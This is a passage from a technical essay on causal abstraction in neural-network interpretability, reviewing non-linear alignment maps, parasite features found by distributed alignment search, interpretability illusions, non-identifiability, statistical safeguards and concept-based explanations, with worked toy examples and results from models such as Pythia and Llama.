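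The most complex maps also reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task. It has to exclude such networks because a swap between an input and itself changes nothing, so the network must give the right answer without help from the map. But researchers almost never sample a swap like that. Nearly all of their swaps create combinations that no input produces, and for these a flexible map can supply the answer.

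A more direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen themselves. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does too. Two algorithms solve it:

- *And-Or-And* works out P, whether the first and second pairs both match, and Q, whether the second and third both match. It answers "true" if either P or Q is true.
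- *And-Or* works out R, whether the second pair matches, and S, whether the first or the third does. It answers "true" if both R and S are true.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store P and Q in its second layer, and another to store R and S there. They then looked for both algorithms in that layer of each network.

| Network | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
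| trained to use And-Or-And | rotation | perfect | about 0.75 |
| trained to use And-Or-And | non-linear | almost perfect | almost perfect |
| trained to use And-Or | rotation | about 0.65 | perfect |
| trained to use And-Or | non-linear | perfect | perfect |

This is the most damaging of their results because the right answer was known. Tests using rotations identified it, but tests using non-linear maps could not distinguish it from the alternative.

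They obtained similar results with Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John by naming the person who receives the drink. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, and answers with the other name.

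The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this, but the models with 31 and 70 million did not. Non-linear maps still matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained copies of all four, and less accurately to the fully trained small models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the largest map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

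### Existence, learnability and new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples or that a learned map will work on inputs it was not trained on. The experiments' results differed on both points.

In the hierarchical equality network, the algorithm that stores the first object had an IIA of around 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map's IIA was no higher than 55 per cent even on its own training data of 1.28 million swaps. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training data to 1,000 swaps, its IIA on those swaps was over 99 per cent. They concluded that the reversible network was too small to learn the very complicated map that the theorem describes.

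They also checked whether the network had lost the first object altogether, and found that no two of 1.28 million random inputs had the same activations. But the network had nearly merged some inputs that differed only in which objects they contained. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on which pairs matched were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs that disagreed were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. Limited capacity explains the failure, but the map needed that much capacity partly because the network had learned to ignore differences between objects.

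Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these experiments as showing that the maps are strikingly hard to find, and say that reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the same kind of map matched most of the other algorithms almost perfectly.

Testing on new inputs weakened the results for language models. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model with 410 million parameters. They could still match it to the trained model, perfectly with a non-linear map and fairly well with a rotation. The map for the untrained model had presumably relied on the particular names in the map's own training data.

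Testing on new inputs distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, but it did not rule out every false match. In the task with three pairs, each object was a random list of numbers, so the test swaps contained objects that were not in the map's training data. The non-linear maps still matched the trained network to an algorithm it did not use. A network that has learned which pairs match may contain enough information for a flexible map to construct either algorithm for any objects.

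### The linear representation hypothesis

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information in linear subspaces of their activations. If this is true, a weighted sum is enough to read a variable, as r₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ was in the two-neuron network. The hypothesis is plausible because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so later layers can easily use information stored this way.

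Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful work with linear maps on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and several other tasks. They add that all of this work assumes a linear map will reveal the relevant variables if they exist, so it could not have found variables stored in other ways. They also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. The Pythia results also favor linear maps, since the rotations tracked what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear maps appealing but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task itself.

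The clearest evidence against the hypothesis comes from small networks. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represented each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. If the first position has a magnitude of 1 and the second 0.1, then "A, B" gives 1 in A's direction and 0.1 in B's, while "A, A" gives 1.1 in A's direction. Both positions use the same directions, so no set of rotated coordinates contains only the second symbol, and a researcher who relies on rotations will not find it.

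Larger models have produced less decisive cases. In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they place numbers on a helix. A single direction can't specify a position on a circle, because most values along it match two points on the circle. But a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can pick out, so copying both of the plane's coordinates together would change the day the model represents. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the hypothesis is about whether features add and scale linearly, not whether each has only one dimension. On that reading, a circle is not a clear counterexample. Geiger, Harding and Icard still expect researchers will need to handle more complicated shapes, and cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues.

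Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that a network uses, but if they allow any map, they will find algorithms that the network does not use. They have not agreed on how to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers who train probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant features linearly.

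### Implementing without explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep their definition. They hold that a network that matches an algorithm under a very complicated map does implement it, because the match gives control. Anyone who has the map can set each of the algorithm's variables without changing the others and get the output the algorithm would give. They suggest reading the proof as a method for gaining this control. Woodward's account of causal explanation is about manipulation and what-if questions, and by that standard an explanation that gives such control doesn't seem to lack anything.

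They argue that such a match may lack explanatory value. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand if we only wanted to account for one network's behaviour on one precisely defined set of inputs. But we have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere or after further training. The "task" we have in mind is also usually vaguer and broader than any list of test cases.

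Their example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the hierarchical equality task's sense. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to do the task with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we would conclude that she had not learned the general algorithm. A match between a network and an algorithm that relies on serial numbers supports no such prediction, because nobody has assigned numbers to the arrows.

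Control over the network's answer deserves less credit in the addition example, because overwriting the output directly would have given the same control. The network's early layers supplied only a label for the input, and its late layers only turned the chosen activations into the chosen output. The designer of the map did the adding in between. So even for a fixed network and a fixed set of inputs, we can also require that the network, rather than the map, do the calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard's test of new inputs is a good way to check this in practice, because a map that contains only stored answers will have none for new inputs.

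### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the link between causal variables and prediction in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks, one of which was to say whether an item's price lies between two other prices. The model was right 96 per cent of the time on ordinary prompts but only 91 per cent when they changed the currency format, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They aimed to predict which of the new answers were wrong without looking at the correct answers.

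Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores a variable of a known algorithm for the task.
2. Run the model on the altered prompt and record that variable's activations.
3. Copy these activations into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the output is the one the algorithm predicts. In the simplest case, the swap should carry the model's answer to the altered prompt over to the ordinary ones.

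If nine out of ten swaps give the predicted output, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the altered prompt is probably right. The reasoning is that a model still using its usual algorithm should have put a usable value in the usual place.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from activations, regardless of what the activations do. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random right answer than to a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows one change for each task.

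| Task | Change to the prompts | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Best of the confidence scores and ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparing prices | different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| indirect object identification | different language | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| recalling facts | different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.858 |
| multiple-choice exams | added distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 |
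| following instructions | different wording | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 |

Each task had two such changes, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. On average it improved on the earlier methods by 13.84 per cent. The advantage was smaller for the exams, probably because the questions range from law to algebra and share only the algorithm for choosing an option.

On ordinary prompts, by contrast, knowing the causes gave little or no advantage. A probe on the last piece of text in the price prompts scored 0.955, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. A probe on the activations of the causal variables also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693. So for prices, at least, counterfactual simulation held up better because it swapped the variables into other runs, not just because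 it used their locations.

Matches with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but only until the IIA approached 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers had a very high IIA but still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They suggest choosing the match that predicts better when two have a similar IIA.

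In this study, the researchers predicted only whether the model's answer would be right, not what it would output if wrong. They also had to know an algorithm for the task beforehand, and they used only linear maps. The results therefore support the claim that good causal matches can predict behaviour, but they do not show that the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues would fail to predict it.

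### From causes to predictions

Geiger, Harding and Icard's new predictive standard makes sense only for accounts that have already passed the causal test, where it helps researchers choose among matches they cannot distinguish using swaps. Prediction alone would admit far too many accounts. On one of the altered tasks, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.931, but that confidence doesn't show how the model reached the answer. Income likewise predicts the postcode lender's decisions well without showing how the lender makes them.

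This still changes the requirement. Chalmers hoped that the right causal conditions would determine what a system computes, but the theorem shows that the conditions in use do so only if we also limit the maps. Limiting them by what they predict seems better than arbitrarily allowing only rotations. If a non-linear map keeps working on new names, as it did for the trained Pythia model, its non-linearity is not a good reason to reject it.

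A drawback of this reply is that whether an explanation is good depends on which predictions someone needs. And-Or-And and And-Or give the same output for every input, so either works for a person who only wants to predict the network's ordinary answers. But they imply different behavior when part of the network breaks. Suppose further training damages the network so that one stored variable is always false. If that variable is P, the network should still answer "true" when the second and third pairs match, but if it is R, the network should never answer "true". An engineer who plans to retrain the network therefore has a reason to care which algorithm it uses. Huang and colleagues changed the prompts but did not retrain the model, so their results do not bear on this part of the reply.

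## Is a match under a simple mapping enough?

An unrestricted alignment map can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task, so most researchers allow only linear maps. A linear map cannot store a list of answers, but it can combine two unrelated things inside a network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that distributed alignment search (DAS) can then find a variable that the network never uses.

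### A neuron that does nothing

In one example, a language model correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", and one direction in its activations controls which verb it produces. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the subject's gender cannot affect the verb through it, and the enlarged model gives exactly the same outputs as before.

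Suppose the number direction has the value −0.5 for every singular subject, and the model answers "are" when the value is above 0. If we write each state as (gender, number), "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is". Now suppose a researcher who suspects that feminine subjects take plural verbs picks the direction halfway between gender and number, v = (1, 1)/√2, and copies the value along v from the woman sentence into the run on the man sentence. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along v is (1, 1). Adding it moves the man sentence's state to (0, 0.5), so the model answers "are".

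| Copied from the woman's run | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| the gender neuron | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| the number direction | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| both | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| the value along v | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The swap has the predicted effect, although the hypothesis is false. The gender neuron distinguishes the sentences, the number direction changes the verb, and only the researcher's choice of v connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature. It consists of a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, and a causally unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. This can happen in real models without adding a neuron, because they often contain information that they don't use for the task.

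### When a linear map can make the connection

A general linear map can do more than v does. It can read the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction, multiply it by some factor k, and add the result along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists under three assumptions:

- **Steerability.** Pushing the state past a threshold along the steering direction produces one output, and pushing it past the opposite threshold produces the other.
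- **Discrimination.** Along the discriminative direction, a gap separates all inputs that have the property from all inputs that lack it.
- **Sufficient separation.** The gap is wide enough, compared with the variation inside each group, for a single k to work for every swap.

For example, suppose feminine subjects have values from 1 to 1.2 along the discriminative direction, and masculine subjects have values from −1.2 to −1. Suppose also that ordinary states lie between −0.5 and 0.5 along the steering direction, with thresholds at −2 and 2. Subjects of different genders are at least 2 apart, and k times that difference must be enough to move a state by more than 2.5, from −0.5 past 2, so k must be more than 1.25. Subjects of the same gender are at most 0.2 apart, and k times that difference must move a state by less than 1.5, the distance from 0.5 to 2, so k must be less than 7.5. Any k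 between 1.25 and 7.5 meets both conditions.

Like the theorem on unrestricted maps, the proof also requires the network to already give the algorithm's answer on every input, a condition missing from this list. A normal English model doesn't meet this condition for the gender rule, since it produces "The woman is". For that rule, a parasite feature can imitate the effect of changing the gender, but the algorithm still gets ordinary sentences wrong.

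Rotations, which DAS normally uses, can't scale up a difference. If the two directions are at right angles, swapping one rotated coordinate passes on at most half of the difference between the genders. In the example that is 1.2, too little to reach either threshold. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to lie much further apart. In the example, each group would have to be more than 2.5 from zero instead of more than 1. Allowing only rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

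### Gender and verbs, and carrying the one

To test whether this happens in real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two of the rotated coordinates. They trained one on Pythia-1b to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, and it had a strong effect on sentences outside its training data. Plain rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

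The more flexible map outperformed a rotation in only one of two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, swaps multiplied the odds of the verb form that the gender rule predicts by about 17 with the more flexible map and by about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, swaps multiplied the odds by about 12 with either kind of map. Rotations may have found parasite features in GPT-2 Medium, though Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

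Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so that match is harmless. The second experiment concerned a variable that researchers had actually proposed, in an established benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and they suggested that it might do so the way children learn to, by carrying a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91 but not in 18 + 11 = 29, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Earlier attempts to find this variable with rotations had failed, but the slightly more flexible map produced a match.

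Sutter and colleagues then moved test prompts to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map had transformed, and recorded how the output changed. For a genuine variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in Pythia, prompts with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the plural region. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, but all of them were in a neutral region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it.

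They also removed the plane from the model's activations, and accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random planes from the same layer left it at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13 over ten trials. The found plane mattered slightly more than a random one, but the model could still add almost perfectly without it. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for removed parts, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane.

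In a further test that is harder to explain away, they trained the same kind of map to change the answer by some other number whenever the carry changed. For example, with 7, the swap between the two sums above should give 84. This worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every number from 1 to 9. Llama surely has no variable for carrying a seven, so if the method succeeds just as well for 7 as for 10, its success for 10 is poor evidence of a carry variable. The result isn't evidence against one either, and Sutter and colleagues note that Llama might represent the carry non-linearly.

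New inputs don't always expose a parasite feature. In another task, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to link food with negative sentiment and entertainment with positive. On nouns and adjectives absent from the training data, swapping the topic still made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other one. A careful test would find a flaw in the match, because swaps between two sentences about the same topic also changed the probabilities.

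### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The dispute began with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x, using three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x, which the output ignores
- h₂ = 0, whatever the input
- h₃ = x
- y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. But with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the value along (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 4 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ alone also gives 5. A researcher might conclude that h₁ and h₂ together carry the input to the output, even though h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it never varies in normal operation.

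Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the swap no longer has an effect. The second is to compare how much ordinary inputs vary along each part of the direction, which shows that h₂ is dormant.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a direction can be faithful even if it includes a part that later layers ignore. In the toy network, for example, h₁ and h₃ both receive x, so the network encodes x along (1, 0, 1). Half of that direction is the disconnected neuron, but swapping the value along that direction still reproduces the network's normal behavior, so the swap is not illusory.

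Sutter and colleagues object to joining two causally unrelated directions, not to using ignored directions in itself. Neither of the joined directions has to be disconnected or dormant. For example, a real model might use its gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", so removing the parts the model ignores would not remove that direction. They treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

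This diagnosis needs an account of when two directions are unrelated, which Sutter and colleagues admit is hard to define. They think it is generally sufficient that the directions concern features that are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction leaves the effect of the other unchanged. Gender and verb number meet the first condition because English grammar doesn't link them. For carrying, the researcher was trying to find out whether the two features are linked, so the conclusion has to rest on the model's internal geometry, the removal test and the swaps for other numbers.

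In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues point out that a swap can push a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. This is harmless if the unusual part of the state doesn't affect behaviour, but pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. The swap on h₁ and h₂ is pernicious because it sets a dormant neuron to 2.

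Checking for unusual states would help less with parasite features. The number direction is active whenever a subject is plural, so pushing the man's state to 0.5 may produce a state that is common in the model, although it is unusual for a sentence about one man to produce it.

### A part that does more than the whole

In the table for the gender neuron, copying both coordinates does nothing, but copying only the value along v changes the verb. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study this kind of result in general in *Whose Effect Is It?* and prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, copying the value along v raises the number value by 1, and copying the value along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, would lower it by 1, so copying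 the whole state has an effect of 0.

Copying the whole state involves no training, so it measures what the network itself produces at that place. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of 4,630 combinations of a layer and a part of the sentence where copying the whole state had no clear effect.

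They attribute most of the excess to how researchers usually train DAS. The loss keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with the largest possible effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, the learned effect stayed close to that target. They recommend reporting every learned effect next to the whole-state effect at the same place, and not treating the excess as stronger evidence.

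This comparison would expose the gender rule, because copying the whole state from a sentence about a woman into one about a man doesn't make the verb plural. It wouldn't detect the illusion in Makelov and colleagues' toy example, where the false direction and the whole state both give 5. A direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state without being false. Makelov and colleagues tested a direction in a language model that lowered the score for the right name by 140.7 per cent, while copying the whole state lowered it by 123.6 per cent, and they had good evidence that the direction was faithful. The comparison is also of little use for the carry variable, because copying the whole state from 18 + 11 would also copy all the other information about that sum.

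### Several perfect matches for one network

Even without illusions, one network can match several algorithms. Suppose a network copies its three inputs into three hidden neurons and then adds them in one step. The base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6].

| Proposed algorithm | Neurons that stand for the partial sum | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds the first two numbers first | 1 and 2 | 9 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 |
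| adds the last two first | 2 and 3 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| adds the first and last first | 1 and 3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 |

Each algorithm passes every possible swap under a very simple alignment, even though the network never computes a partial sum. If the network copied the three numbers into a second hidden layer before adding them, each algorithm would fit there too, making six perfect matches.

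Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when the available data cannot single out one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that causal abstraction has this problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that non-identifiability underlies many failures in interpretability. They cite exhaustive studies of toy models that found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Overdetermination creates the same problem in the search for circuits, because when two pathways are redundant, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour as well as a circuit with only the other.

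Parasite features are a separate problem from non-identifiability, because even if an algorithm matches a network in exactly one way, that match could be parasitic. They also make non-identifiability worse by adding matches that a good test would reject.

Méloux and colleagues say that an explanation does not have to be unique. On their pluralist view, a researcher chooses which causal questions to answer, what form the explanation may take and how to measure its errors, and different purposes justify different choices. Once these choices are made, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Explanations may still tie, in which case the researcher should report that several remain.

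This works well for the addition network. All three algorithms are true if we take them to mean only that swapping two neurons has the same effect as swapping the sum of their values. They conflict if we take them to describe the order in which the network adds. Swapping one neuron at a time shows that the network stores each number separately, so we no longer have a reason to say that it adds any two of them first.

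So several explanations of one network can be acceptable, as long as they give the same answer to the question someone wants answered. This does not make the gender rule acceptable. People can choose which questions to ask about the model, but "Does it use a plural verb after *the woman*?" has only one correct answer.

### What the safeguards rule out

Researchers have proposed several further checks, which guard against different errors.

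| Safeguard | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| repeating the analysis on untrained networks | results that the method produces without any training of the network | a parasite feature made from things the network has learned |
| error bounds on the score | a high score that comes from luck or from stopping at a convenient moment | a false explanation with a high score |
| conditions on blocks of coordinates | disagreements that are only about coordinates | the wrong blocks or the wrong algorithm |
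| intervening on parts that the explanation leaves out | explanations that omit something important | omissions that matter only on untested inputs |

The "dead salmons" in the title refer to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues propose a similar check for interpretability, in which researchers repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If b of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

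They tried this on probes of the language model BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on random copies only in the middle layers. Probing gives evidence only of association. For causal methods, beating a random network is an easy test to pass. The gender rule in Pythia uses what the model has really learned about gender and number, so a trained network could easily do better than a random one.

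Asiaee addresses uncertainty in the scores. Under a standard bound, estimating an IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence requires 738 randomly chosen swaps, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance. A researcher who checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good, or who tests many candidates and reports the best, needs wider bounds. Asiaee gives bounds that remain valid under repeated checking, and a version that narrows quickly when the scores vary little. For a circuit of 13 components in GPT-2 Small, certifying an average recovery of at least 90 per cent took 102 tests with this version, compared with 1,875 with the simpler bound.

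A certificate applies only to the kind of intervention tested. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer and compared the result with the original. The two agreed 99 per cent of the time when each kept neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Asiaee states that good estimates do not show that the explanation captures the right causal structure. For example, the map that changes sums by 7 could receive an excellent certificate.

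Some explanations disagree only because they use different coordinates. A concept may occupy a block of several coordinates, and two training runs may arrange the coordinates within that block differently. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that rearranging each block internally and then moving coordinates to new positions preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, as long as we keep track of which block each coordinate belongs to. Any other reversible change of coordinates breaks at least one of these abstractions.

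Mixing blocks can change what an edit does. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two one-coordinate blocks with values 0 or 1, and we replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ xor x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting y₁ to the value of x₂ instead of to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits of whole blocks between small networks trained separately on artificial data, and the edits kept approximately their intended effects. But their theorem assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are already correct, and only five of the eleven networks reconstructed the data accurately enough to use.

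The most direct way to judge a test is to try it where the answer is already known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty measures of how good an explanation is, using ten systems that each had an agreed explanation and deliberately broken versions of it. Measures based on outputs, or on what information the system contains, did not reliably separate the valid explanations from the broken ones. Only causal measures did, and only when they also involved intervening on variables that the explanation leaves out. IIA falls short of this standard because it compares only outputs. The paper's own measure passed on all ten systems, and its value could stabilize after as few as 30 interventions.

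Intervening on omitted parts would expose the gender rule in the imaginary model. The explanation covers only the direction v, but pushing the state along the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, can also change the verb. If the researcher assigns the number direction to a variable for number, only the gender neuron is left out, and changing it has no effect. The check would be less clear in a real language model, because many omitted parts affect the output a little. Parasite features also arise when a researcher trains the mapping to succeed, whereas Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues built the mappings for their ten systems by hand, so their results do not show how well the measure would perform against a learned mapping.

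## Must an explanation be put in concepts people already have?

An explanation can pass every causal test and still be useless if its variables mean nothing to the person who asked for it. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, raised this problem for networks that detect pedestrians in photographs. A causal model with one variable for each neuron is correct, but "neuron 212 caused the detection" doesn't help most people. They also can't ask their own questions, such as whether the network would have detected a pedestrian whose head was hidden, because they have no way to express them in terms of single neurons.

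Harradon and colleagues trained small networks to compress a pedestrian detector's activations into a few features while keeping the detector's final answers the same. They switched features off at random, recorded what happened in later layers, and fitted a causal model to the results. They defined a feature's effect as how much setting it changes the probability of an output, compared with leaving it alone. A feature that seemed to follow a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097, and one that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of 0.0007.

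The researchers chose the names "outline" and "feet" by looking at photographs with similar values of each feature. Nothing in the training tied the features to those concepts, so the names could be wrong even if the effects were right. A concept map has to provide the link between features and concepts.

### A network, a map and a causal model

The framework of Bjøru and colleagues has three parts. The network h turns an image x into a prediction. The map α builds the image from a list of concept values z, such as "young" and "grey hair", and from w, everything in the image that the concepts leave out, so x = α(z, w). The causal model M describes how the concepts affect one another in the world. To find out what h would have predicted if a person had been old, one changes the person's age in M, works out which other concepts would change, uses α to draw the new image, and runs h on it.

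Bjøru and colleagues tried this on a network that labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. For one woman labelled young, α produced four older versions of her.

| Version | Network's label |
|---|---|
| older | young |
| older, with grey hair | old |
| older, with glasses | old |
| older, with grey hair and glasses | old |

The answer therefore depends on how likely she would be to have grey hair or glasses if she were old. M gives her a 7.4 per cent chance of grey hair and about a 5 per cent chance of glasses. The probability that the network would label her old is 1 − (0.926 × 0.949), or about 0.12.

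Each part affects this number. Without h, an analyst would be describing the woman rather than the network, and would say that an old woman is certainly old. The number is as low as 0.12 because the network makes mistakes. Without α, the analyst would know how often old women have grey hair, but not what the network does with a picture of grey hair. Without M, the analyst would have to change her age and leave everything else unchanged, and the answer would be 0.

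A faulty part can be worse than a missing one because the method still produces a number. Bjøru and colleagues fitted M to photographs of celebrities, and in the resulting model about three quarters of people never go grey. If M gave this woman a 60 per cent chance of grey hair, the same network and map would give 0.62 instead of 0.12. Their α had learned age only as "young" or "old", so it could make a middle-aged face look younger or older even when age was supposed to stay fixed. If the label then changed, the explanation might wrongly attribute the change to the new hair colour when the altered face had caused it.

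The choice of concepts matters too. Suppose an analyst explains the postcode lender's network using only the concept "income", and trains α on the applicants' files. Most people with higher incomes in those files live in North, so when α turns a lower-income file into a higher-income one, it will usually change the postcode as well. The network will then approve the application, and the explanation will attribute the approval to income. Bjøru and colleagues warn about merging concepts in this way, and advise against choosing concepts based on what the network ought to use.

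### When a machine's concept matches a person's

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define when a machine's variable can be given a human name. They imagine a person turning knobs, one for each concept the person understands, and watching how the machine's variables change. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable predictably, and no other knob moves it, the person can call that variable "size".

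In their notation, each machine variable that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where G_π(j) is the one human concept that goes with it, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is the rule connecting them. The representation is aligned if it meets two conditions:

- **No mixing.** As long as the matching concept stays fixed, the variable does not change, even if someone forces the other concepts to change.
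- **A simple rule.** As the concept increases, the variable always rises on average or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, a property that researchers have often treated as a sign of interpretability. But disentanglement is not enough for alignment. For example, a variable that is 2 for small objects, 3 for medium ones and 1 for large ones is disentangled, because it depends only on size. A person who gradually increased an object's size would see the variable rise and then fall, and would have trouble recognising it as size.

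They relax the definition for concepts that belong together. For example, a machine may store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of left–right and up–down. Neither machine variable matches a single human concept, but together the two variables match the two concepts. The person must still be able to follow the rule connecting the two pairs, and only a study with people can establish whether they can.

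The concepts in the definition are those of a particular person. An explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", even though a patient would not understand it. An alignment map between a network and an algorithm, by contrast, need not involve anyone's vocabulary.

A machine's variables can match a person's concepts without matching the causal relations between them. Marconato and colleagues consider a machine with variables for a piece of metal's temperature and colour, each perfectly aligned with a person's concept. The person knows that heating metal changes its colour, but if nothing inside the machine connects the two variables, overwriting the temperature leaves the colour unchanged. So even when every variable is named correctly, one still has to test what happens inside the machine when those variables change.

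### Right labels, wrong concept

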